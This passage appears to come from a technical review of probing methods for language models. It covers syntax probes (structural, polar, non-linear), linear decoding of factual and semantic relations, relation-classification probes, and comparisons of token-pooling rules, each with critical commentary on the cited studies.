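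Average scores also hide large differences between types of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* scored each type separately in five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. The probe did very well on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", and badly on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". For BERT-base, three quantities accounted for about 74% of the variation among 42 types of link:

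- the average distance in the text between the two words, on a log scale
- the spread of those distances
- the diversity of the words that serve as heads

Links were harder to recover when the words were farther apart or the heads were more varied. The study treats the effect of varied heads as a sign that the models' syntax is only partly abstract, since a fully general representation of a relation should not depend on which words fill it. That reading is reasonable, but a probe trained on a limited set of sentences might also do worse on varied words, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

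More recent models give similar trees, and their distances contain some details that the trees leave out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then applied the probes to questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
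- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The link between "him" or "he" and the verb after it has length 1 in all three trees. But in most layers of each of the 13 models, the probe put the two words farther apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. The differences were around 0.1 to 0.3, on typical distances of 2 to 3.

The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the two words are adjacent in both the first question and the third. Chen and Chin suggest that the models group words into the clause-like units that Noam Chomsky calls phases. A simpler possible explanation is that only "he ate" has a subject form matched with a tensed verb. To test this, they replaced the hidden state of the main verb ("expect" or "think") with one from the other kind of question and left the words unchanged.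 The distance changed as predicted in both directions in 10 of the 13 models, so the form of "he ate" is probably not the whole explanation.

### Adding direction and type

A distance shows neither the direction nor the type of a link, so the structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, "cat" and "mouse" are each one link from "chases".

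Hewitt and Manning recovered the direction of links with a second probe. It has its own matrix B, trained so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² of a word's projected vector matches the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. When two words are linked, the deeper one is the dependent. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained network. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the two probes to build directed trees, but these trees did not include the types of the links.

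Information about grammatical relations may also lie in the projected vectors themselves, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) had begun to study alongside the distances. The polar probe, introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, builds on this idea by keeping the structural probe's distances and adding the direction from one projected word to the other.

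In the earlier example, the step from "The" to "cat" is (1, 0) and the step from "cat" to "sleeps" is (0, 1). If determiner links pointed along (1, 0) in every sentence and subject links along (0, 1), the angle of a step would give the type of link. Its sign would give the direction, because the step from "cat" back to "The" is (−1, 0), which lies on the same line but points the opposite way.

Training pushes the vectors towards such an arrangement. For every two links with difference vectors s and s′, the probe adds an angular loss:

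( cos(Bs, Bs′) − t )²

Here t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the loss is lowest when links of the same type are parallel and links of different types are perpendicular. The full objective is the structural probe's loss plus ten times the angular loss. The researchers then average the projected links of each type into a prototype. They assign a new link the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with it, and use the sign of that cosine to decide which word is the head.

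They trained the probe on 11,827 English sentences from web pages, emails and reviews, using hidden states from layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. To test the angles alone, they measured how often two links of the same type had a higher cosine than two links of different types. This measure is an AUC, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Vectors | AUC for link type |
| --- | --- |
| Polar probe | 95% |
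| Hidden states without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained language model | 50% |

A stricter measure is the share of links for which the polar probe gets the two words, the direction and the type all correct. This share was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2 and 60.6% for Mistral. On Llama-2 it was roughly 90% higher than the structural probe's, though the comparison is not very demanding because the structural probe was not trained to separate types. The two probes did equally well on undirected links without types. The polar probe worked best with about 128 dimensions.

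BERT-large did better than the other two models although it has about a twentieth as many weights. A likely reason is that only BERT reads in both directions, so it can adapt the hidden state of "The" to the word that follows.

The 80% for hidden states without a probe is surprisingly high. The study attributes this to nouns, verbs and other word classes forming clusters, which makes the step from an article to a noun look similar in every sentence. The polar probe may rely on the same clusters. If so, it could label many links correctly by recognising an article and a noun, without any representation of the link between them. The comparison with the untrained model does not rule this out, because that model's word vectors are presumably random too and so do not cluster by word class. Hewitt and Manning's untrained network at least started from ELMo's trained word vectors. A polar probe on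 trained word vectors passed through a random network would be a better baseline. Separate scores for subjects and objects would also help, as both usually link a noun to a verb.

Researchers have since applied the idea beyond grammar. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) used polar probes to read family trees, metro maps and other relations from the hidden states of models that had just processed text describing them.

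### A non-linear structural probe

A linear projection might also miss structure that the hidden states hold in a more complicated form. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried several alternatives with the same number of trained weights. The most successful replaces the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp( −‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets the scale. With hidden states from the final layer of a multilingual BERT, this increased the share of correct links in all six languages tested. The score rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also point out that the formula resembles the way attention compares two positions, and suggest that this is why it works.

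The results don't really support that conclusion. The new distance goes up whenever the old one does, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so the linear and non-linear formulas produce the same tree for any given B. A linear probe with the better B would have scored just as well.

The improvement must come from how the formula affects training. Its value cannot exceed 2, so word pairs that are far apart have little influence on B, and training mainly fits the close pairs that determine the tree. White and colleagues mention this focus as a partial explanation. It is also consistent with the drop in their other measure, the rank correlation over all pairs, in English, Finnish and Korean. The experiment is better evidence that the original training loss was not ideal for recovering trees than that a linear probe cannot recover syntax.

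### Small phrases before whole clauses

The structural probe works best in the middle layers of BERT, but a single score per layer does not show whether all parts of the tree become readable in the same layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examined the large-scale and small-scale structure of the tree separately. In "The concert caused a major stir", the large-scale structure consists of the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir", and the small-scale structure consists of the links inside "The concert" and "a major stir".

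For each layer ℓ, the researchers took a weighted average of a word's hidden states from the bottom of the model up to that layer, with trained weights, and fitted a structural probe to the result. They then calculated an expected layer for each part of the tree:

E = Σ_ℓ ℓ · ( S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1) ) / ( S(L) − S(0) )

S(ℓ) is the share of correct links at layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. If S(ℓ) is 40% at layer 0, 60% at layer 1 and 70% from layer 2 on, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3. A low value means that most of the improvement comes in the early layers.

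The researchers used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the large-scale structure had the highest expected layer for all four sentence patterns. They call this a bottom-up order because the links inside phrases become readable before the links that join the phrases to the main verb. In GPT-2 small and medium, the two kinds of structure became readable at about the same depth.

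The order in BERT is clearer than the reason for it. Links inside a phrase tend to be short, while the link from a verb to its object often crosses several words. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* found that BERT's deeper layers are better at recovering long links, and counts this as support for the bottom-up account. But the result would be the same if short links became readable before long ones regardless of their place in the tree. Comparing large-scale and small-scale links of equal length would show whether their place in the tree matters.

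*Derivational Probing* also looked for a connection with the model's mistakes. It gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked whether BERT assigned a higher probability to the correct one. The large-scale structure tended to become readable earlier than usual when BERT-base failed, and later than usual when BERT-large failed. The study suggests that there is an ideal depth for combining the parts of a sentence, but this is little more than a hypothesis, because the two models failed on only 16 and 17 pairs and the effects point in opposite directions.

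### What the constraints on the probe add

A structural probe can compute little of a sentence's tree by itself, because it uses one matrix for all sentences and applies it to each word's hidden state separately. If two words are close together in one sentence's tree and far apart in another's, the difference has to come from the hidden states. An 80% score from such a probe is therefore more informative than the same score from a large network that takes in every word at once. Together with the weak results for untrained networks, the probe's score shows that much of a sentence's dependency structure can be decoded from frozen models that never received a parse tree in training.

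This could be true even if the models contain nothing like a tree, because B may have learned to estimate the distances from simpler information about each word and its neighbours. The probes' errors are compatible with this explanation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy falls for words that are far apart or deep in the tree, and it cites earlier evidence that the probes generalise poorly to sentences made of nonsense words.

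A model may also encode a readable tree without using it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* distinguishes whether a model has learned syntax from the narrower question of whether a particular probe can extract it, and answers only the narrower question. Seven years later, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* still describes the models' use of this structure as unproven.

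## Decoding experiments on facts and word relations

A factual relation, unlike a parse tree, may depend on knowledge from outside the sentence. To complete "Jackie Shroff is the father of" with "Tiger Shroff", a language model needs information about the family from its training. A probe for factual relations can therefore pick up knowledge stored in the model, information stated in the text, or both. Researchers have worked out roughly how a model retrieves a stored fact, which suggests which hidden states a probe should read.

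### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose the name "Jackie Shroff" splits into the tokens "Jackie" and "Shroff". The model processes tokens from left to right, so the hidden state at "Jackie" cannot reflect the surname. The hidden state at "Shroff" is the first that can reflect the whole name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps:

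1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. For "Shroff", this might include acting, Bollywood and the names of relatives.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, here "is the father of", to the last position before the answer.
3. In later layers, attention heads at that last position draw on the subject's last token and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

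One experiment examined when information about the subject and the relation reaches the last position of a prompt. It used GPT-2 and GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

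The logit lens applies a model's own output matrix to a hidden state to see what the state contains. For the subject "Iron Man", it gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, almost half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%.

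In GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the correct answer first for 68% of the prompts. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The subject's state thus contains many facts, and attention has to select the right one.

Newer studies complicate this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that attention matters more than the MLPs for storing facts in Qwen-based models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used questions whose answers depend on the year. It found one route through the subject's last token and another in which information about the year goes directly to the final position, where the MLPs compute the answer.

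Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's tokens must pass through. The set had about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the starting vector, and often skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, a different and usually deeper set of layers also worked.

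In another test, they gave the later layers the finished hidden state of the right subject but replaced its earlier states with those of another subject. Llama then failed to give the correct answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56%. The conflicting earlier states may have caused some of these failures. Still, a probe that reads one hidden state could miss information that the model normally takes from several layers.

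### One matrix and one offset per relation

If the name of Jackie Shroff's child is somewhere in the hidden state at "Shroff", a simple formula might be able to extract it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried

o ≈ β W s + b

where s is the hidden state at the subject's last token and o is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and offset b, and β is a scaling factor.

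This isn't an ordinary probe, because nobody trains W on labelled answers. It comes from the language model's own slopes. For a given subject, the Jacobian J is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of o changes with the j-th number of s. If F is the calculation that the model performs from s to o, the formula uses averages over eight example subjects:

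W = mean( J_i )

b = mean( F(s_i) − J_i s_i )

If F were linear, the slopes would be the same for every subject and the formula would be exact. The more F curves, the more the slopes differ and the worse their average fits a new subject. In practice the averaged slopes were too shallow, so Hernandez and colleagues set β above 1.

They tested the formula on 47 relations, covering facts, common sense and links between words. Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the formula predicts the same next token as the full model. It did so for most subjects in 48% of the relations. But no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness when the relation was a company's chief executive, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. A model can evidently recall a relation well even when this kind of formula cannot decode it.

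Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to edit hidden states. For example, to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, they calculated the change to s that should produce that answer. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the formula matched the model's predictions. This is evidence that the formula finds directions that affect the model's answers, not just directions that correlate with them.

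A further experiment shows that a fact can be decodable even when the model's answer is wrong. The researchers repeated a falsehood in the prompt, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had the model complete the same statement. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the formula to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer in 54%.

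Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in faithfulness across relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference depends less on the relation than on how prominent the answer is in the subject's hidden state.

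To test this, they built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using no information about the relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers. Over 28 relations, these rankings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and for three of those the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better, though only barely in one case. The results support the general idea reasonably well, but this particular readout doesn't seem essential to it.

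Some high scores also come from easy answers. Both studies check only the first token of the answer. When the question was a person's university, OLMo answered just "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the formula gets full credit for matching that.

Much of the relation may be in the offset b rather than the matrix W. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12, and the number stayed at 12 when they replaced its W-dependent term with the one from the formula for largest cities. The opposite swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The offset alone gave no correct answers.

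In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. Several formulas scored above 70% on relations other than their own, often because the two relations concern the same broad property, such as gender. Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas extract properties like "country of X" rather than specific relations.

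They also compressed the 47 matrices, which contain about 788 million numbers, into networks with fewer than a million numbers. These networks fitted the facts better than the matrices did, but they were trained on the correct answers, while the original method uses only eight examples per relation. On new facts from an extended set of 79 relations, the compressed networks scored 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the relation's most common answer. The compression shows that the matrices have a lot in common, but not that they are good decoders.

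### Facts as parts of the subject's vector

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why linear decoding might work. In the simplest version, each subject's vector has a separate block of numbers for each relation. The vector for Ada Lovelace would have one block representing her birthplace, London, and another representing her field of work, mathematics.

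When a query names a relation, a small MLP lets the matching block through and suppresses the rest. It can do this with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The MLP then acts as a selector for any subject and does not need to store the facts itself.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact this way if its vectors have

d = 6 R log N + 1

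dimensions, where N is the number of subjects and R the number of relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation. In the alternative account, where the weights of the network act as a lookup table, the number of those weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The total storage is similar, though, because every new subject still needs its own vector.

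The theory only shows that such a solution exists, so the researchers also trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations with random answers. With 128 dimensions, the models learned every fact. When the subjects' vectors were frozen at random values, learning 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. A linear map for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but did no better than chance on the frozen ones.

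In the most convincing test, the researchers froze a trained network, invented new facts and used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode them. The network recalled many of the new facts without further training, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. The errors of models with too few dimensions also suggest that they were not using a lookup table. In 78–84% of these errors, the model gave an answer that was correct for the subject but belonged to a different relation.

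Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained language models, which have many layers and learn facts that are not random. They then repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with facts. Using only facts the models could recall, the probes ranked the answer's first token first in the whole vocabulary 53–55% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. Decoding worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers, which fits the idea that earlier layers fill in the subject's attributes. These results are correlational, so they do not show that large models use the same selector as the one-layer network.

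If a person's vector contains the name of their child, a probe can find the name even in a text that never mentions children. Researchers therefore need separate tests with invented relations to show that a probe reads what a document states.

### Classifying the relation between two names

The formulas above predict the answer from a subject and a relation. Popovič and Färber instead give a probe two names, and it predicts which relation connects them.

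One example describes a woman as the wife of Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The prompt blanks out both men's names and then fills them in, as described earlier. The probe reads the hidden state just before "Tiger", where the recall account predicts that information about the relation has already reached that position. The correct label for the men's relation is "child", although the sentence states only the woman's relation to each man.

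**Splitting the attention output by head.** The output of an attention step is the sum of the contributions of its heads. At position t, head h contributes

Δ_h(t) = W_h Σ_j a_h(t, j) v_h(j)

Here a_h(t, j) is the attention weight on position j, v_h(j) is the value vector from that position, and W_h is the head's output matrix. Popovič and Färber treat each number in these vectors, across all heads and layers, as a possible feature. For each relation, they keep the 3,000 features that best separate its training examples from the others, and train a linear probe on those features.

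The sentences come from FewRel, a dataset for learning relations from few examples. Popovič and Färber used a subset with 16 relation types and 700 sentences per type. In the easier test, each round draws five relations and trains a new probe on five examples of each. The ranges below cover Qwen3-4B and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
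| Contribution of each head | 89.7–91.1% |
| The same contributions, passed on into the MLP | 88.4–90.9% |
| Attention output, not split by head | 75.1–86.8% |
| MLP state, not split by head | 80.4–86.4% |
| Each head's contribution from the first name's last token | 64.6–65.3% |
| The same contributions, summed over heads | 59.6–60.2% |

Restricting the heads to the first name's last token lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Most of the lost information presumably comes from the words that express the relation, as the recall account would predict. The resulting accuracy of 60–65% is still far above chance, so the first name also carries some information about the relation. For example, if it names a star, the relation is much more likely to be "constellation" than "spouse".

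Splitting the attention output by head helps only when there are enough training examples. With one example per relation, the separate head contributions scored 38–43%, while the unsplit output scored 59–66%. A likely reason is that splitting creates many more candidate features, so more meaningless ones are selected by chance. With one example of each of five relations, a meaningless feature ranks the right example first a fifth of the time.

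Even the best result is below the 97% that specialised systems have reached on a harder version of the FewRel task. The probe also always assigns one of the available relations, so it cannot label two names as unrelated, which a system for extracting relations from documents would need to do constantly.

In a harder test, the probe had to choose among all 16 relations instead of five, and the sentences could mention the two names in either order. The average F1 score fell to between 67% for Qwen3-4B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores behind these averages vary widely, as these for Llama 3.1 8B show.

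| Relation | F1 | Distinct objects in Wikidata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constellation | 99.24% | 88 |
| Voice type | 90.74% | 96 |
| Crosses (as a bridge does a river) | 89.60% | 15,572 |
| Sport | 76.14% | 2,170 |
| Follows (in a series) | 69.82% | 1,706,612 |
| Child | 47.60% | 1,216,423 |
| Mother | 46.54% | 371,609 |
| Spouse | 40.67% | 826,642 |
| Part of | 39.76% | 576,931 |

A probe that detected a family relation but chose at random among "child", "mother" and "spouse" would be right about a third of the time. The actual scores on these relations are only 7 to 14 points higher, so the probe may be detecting mainly that both names belong to people, or that the sentence is about a family.

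Popovič and Färber found four things that go with the precision of the probe:

- Relations with fewer possible objects in the Wikidata knowledge base were easier.
- Relations were harder when the same two entities tended to have other links in Wikidata as well.
- Relations whose example sentences shared more distinctive words were easier.
- Probes were more precise when a small number of attention heads supplied most of their signal.

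The last of these needs no labelled test data, so it could help flag unreliable probes. The others are hard to separate because the eight relations with the fewest possible objects are also the eight whose sentences had a typical word overlap above zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, these eight scored 76–99%, while the other eight scored 40–79%. Sixteen relations are too few to tell whether a narrow range of answers or a recurring vocabulary matters more.

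Another possible explanation is that the probe detects the type of object that comes next. It reads the hidden state just before the second name, when the model is predicting that name, so the state probably reflects the name's type. If the name is a constellation, the relation is obvious. This would explain the weak scores for family relations, where the object is always a person. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe does well on both "crosses" and "located next to a body of water", whose objects are both often rivers. Testing only relations with the same type of object would show how much the probe depends on object type.

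**Tracing a decision to heads and words.** Because the probe is linear, its score is a sum of contributions from the features. For each feature, Popovič and Färber take the difference between the weight for the predicted relation and a weighted average of the weights for the other relations, then multiply it by the feature's value. They add up the results for each head to get a HeadScore. Since each head's contribution is itself a sum over earlier positions, they can also divide the score among the words of the prompt, which gives a TokenScore.

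In a sentence about a bridge over a river, the highest TokenScores often fall on "crosses", the word that expresses the relation. "Bridge" also scores highly, although it only tends to appear with that relation. To find out how much the probes rely on such cues, Popovič and Färber compared the TokenScores with a measure of how typical each word was of the predicted relation in the training sentences.

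The rank correlation between the two was only about 0.1. Slightly under half of the positive TokenScore fell on typical words, and 5–8% of the probes' errors met a fairly strict criterion for relying on those words. Popovič and Färber conclude that word cues are not the main basis for the probes' decisions.

That seems plausible for exact word matches, but the check is weak evidence against shortcuts in general. It estimates the typical words from only five sentences per relation, so it can easily miss a common cue. The strict criterion covers only errors, but a shortcut will often produce the right answer. A probe that recognised the type of object would also pass the check.

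### Relations between word meanings

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied relations between word meanings in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of English words, for each of four relations: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and its reverse, hyponymy. They also added 1,000 unrelated pairs.

They put each pair into short neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. A linear probe then assigned each average to one of the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not raise its accuracy by memorising particular words, which had inflated earlier results on hypernymy in BERT. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

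| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| No relation | 55% | 68% | 93% |

All the scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest model does best throughout. The success with antonyms is interesting because words like "happy" and "sad" occur in similar contexts, which tends to give them similar vectors. In a separate test, cosine similarity between hidden states barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms. Telling them apart requires a trained probe to find the directions along which they differ.

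The probes were sensitive to prompt wording. For Llama, average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47% with a new sentence template, although the best layer still did well. Some of what the probes learned was therefore specific to the three training templates.

Diera and Scherp also tested direction by swapping the two words and switching the labels "hypernymy" and "hyponymy". With Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs originally labeled hypernymy, and from 89% to 65% for pairs originally labeled hyponymy. A probe that ignored word order would have done much worse on the swapped pairs, so the averaged hidden states retain some information about direction.

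Diera and Scherp interpret the larger drop as a weakness in how models encode hyponymy. But swapping the words changes the correct label for a hyponym pair to "hypernymy", so the 65% could equally mean that the probe has trouble recognising hypernymy in those pairs.

**Sparse features.** To find out which parts of the hidden states the probe relied on, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This dictionary had 32,768 features. For each relation, the researchers selected the few hundred features with the largest probe weights.

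Adding these features to the states of unrelated pairs in Llama raised the share that the probe assigned to the target relation, excluding the "no relation" option, by 66–79 percentage points. In GPT-2, the increase was at most 9 points. Removing the features from related pairs in Llama caused the probe to misclassify 24% of synonymy cases and 62% of antonymy cases that it had previously labeled correctly. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

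Hypernymy was easy to add but harder to remove, which Diera and Scherp take as a sign that the model encodes it redundantly. The evidence that hyponymy differs is mixed. Removal reduced the probe's margin about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy, but the probe stopped predicting the correct label at similar rates, 41% for hyponymy and 35% for hypernymy.

These experiments changed the probe's answer, not the language model's, and Diera and Scherp explicitly make no claim about the text the model would go on to write. Because they chose features with large weights in the probe, some effect was almost guaranteed. In Llama, fewer than 1% of the dictionary's features can control the probe's decision.

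### Entities are easier to find than relations

Probes are good at finding names in text, which a system must do before it can relate them. *ToMMeR* (2025) describes a probe with fewer than 300,000 weights that detects mentions of entities from a model's early layers. It found 93% of the mentions in 13 test sets, with an estimated precision of 90%. The result held for models with 14 million to 15 billion weights, and the sets of mentions were very similar across models.

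Detection can also run while the model generates text. Popovič and Färber's earlier system, described in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (2024), reads the hidden states of GPT-2 XL after each new token. It added less than 1% to the model's number of weights and slowed the model by about 1%. But the probe needed labelled examples of text generated by the model itself to find the boundaries of names reliably.

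Relation probes have not reached this level. The FewRel probes receive two names already marked, yet still fall below 50% on family relations when choosing among 16 types. They had only five training examples per relation, which probably explains part of the gap. A more basic difference between the tasks is that a probe can recognise a name from one short stretch of text, while the evidence for a relation may be spread over both names and the words around them.

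## Comparisons of token positions, pooling rules and layers

The small language model Llama-3.2-3B produces 29 hidden states per token, counting the starting vector, so a text of 400 tokens yields 11,600. The evidence for a relation could be in any one of them or spread over several. Most probes take only one or two vectors as input, so researchers have to choose a token position and a layer, or combine hidden states by some rule. Their choice can determine whether a relation looks decodable.

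### From many hidden states to one vector

Let h_1, …, h_T be the hidden states of a text's T tokens at one layer. There are several common ways to get a single vector z from them:

| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Last token | z = h_T |
| Entity token | z = h_e, where e is usually the last token of the entity's name |
| Mean | z = (1/T) Σ_i h_i |
| Maximum | z_j = max_i h_ij, separately for each number j in the vector |
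| Learned attention | z = Σ_i α_i h_i, with α = softmax(s) and s_i = tanh(w · h_i) |
| All tokens and layers | v_l = pool(tokens at layer l), then z = pool(v_0, …, v_L) |

In a left-to-right model, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. But the state at a name belongs to a particular entity, so a probe can take one such vector for each member of a pair. Mean pooling weights every token equally, so in a text of 400 tokens the word "acquired" gets only 1/400 of the weight. Max pooling can preserve a strong signal from a single token, but it mixes values from unrelated parts of the text.

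In learned attention, training adjusts w to change how much weight each token gets. The version in the table comes from *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026). Its tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so one token's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. In a text of 400 tokens, no token can then receive more than about 1.8% of the total weight. This rule can give useful tokens more weight in the average, but it cannot isolate a single word, as attention without the tanh can.

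Apart from the entity token, these rules give one vector for the whole text, which doesn't identify a pair of entities. To score pairs, a probe can pool over each entity's mentions separately. It can also learn separate attention weights for each entity, as *Relational Probing* does for its company embeddings.

### What an average loses

Suppose the vector for "Mary" is (1, 0) and the vector for "John" is (0, 1), whatever the context. The mean is the same in either order:

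Mary, John: ½ [(1, 0) + (0, 1)] = (0.5, 0.5)

John, Mary: ½ [(0, 1) + (1, 0)] = (0.5, 0.5)

A probe that receives only the mean cannot distinguish "Mary pushed John" from "John pushed Mary", because the vector for "pushed" adds the same amount to both. The maximum has the same problem, since it is (1, 1) for both sentences. So does the learned attention in the table, because each weight depends only on the token's own vector. With w = (1, 0), "Mary" gets a weight of 0.68 and "John" gets 0.32 in both sentences.

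Adding a position vector to each token before taking the mean doesn't help either, because both sums include the same two position vectors. The probe has to treat the positions differently. For instance, if it gives the first position a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3, the results for the two token orders are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7).

Hidden states depend on context. The state at "John" after "Mary pushed" differs from the state at "John" at the start of a sentence, so the mean state for "Mary pushed John" will usually differ from the mean for "John pushed Mary". The averaged states in Diera and Scherp's experiment could therefore retain some information about the direction of a relation. Averaging loses only the order information that the model has not put into the individual states, but for some relations that may be most of the order information.

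In *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied encoders, which are networks that turn a three-dimensional CT scan into a list of tokens for a language model. Fine-tuning a language model on each encoder takes hours, so they tested whether a quick probe of the encoder's tokens could predict which encoder would work best. They compared nine encoder variants and 13 probe designs, and calculated the rank correlation between the probe scores and the fine-tuned models' scores.

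For size, density, texture and disease, the correlation was at least 0.57 with every probe design. But for location measurements, such as how far the heart sits to one side and how high a large vein lies in the chest, the correlation was close to 0 when the probe used a mean, a maximum or an average of the largest values. It rose to 0.96 with an attention probe that had a trained vector for each token position.

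The 0.96 reflects how closely the probe's ranking of the encoders matched the ranking from fine-tuning, not how accurate the probe was. The two rankings were nearly the same, but nine encoders are a small sample. For most of them, the position-aware probe put the location measurements in the correct third of their range 52–68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The effect is probably weaker in language models, whose hidden states carry more information about position. Still, the probes without positions worked well on four of the five properties, so a researcher who had used only those probes would have seen no sign of a fault and could easily have concluded that the encoders' tokens contain no useful information about location.

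### Nineteen pooling rules on text

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules for text while holding the rest of the set-up fixed. The benchmark has 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging, and 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. For each concept, a linear probe was trained to separate passages that show it from passages that don't. Agarwal tested 19 rules on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives the mean AUROC for seven of the rules.

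| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of four chunk means | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Weighted by the model's own attention | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Mean | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| One random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Maximum | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
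| Mean over named entities | 0.7430 | 0.7395 | 0.7307 | 0.7377 |

The best rule beat the last token by only 0.0159 on average, but that average includes concepts so easy that every sensible rule scored above 0.9 and concepts so hard that no rule worked. On the six concepts in between, the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token also did much worse on Mistral than on Llama, where it beat the plain mean.

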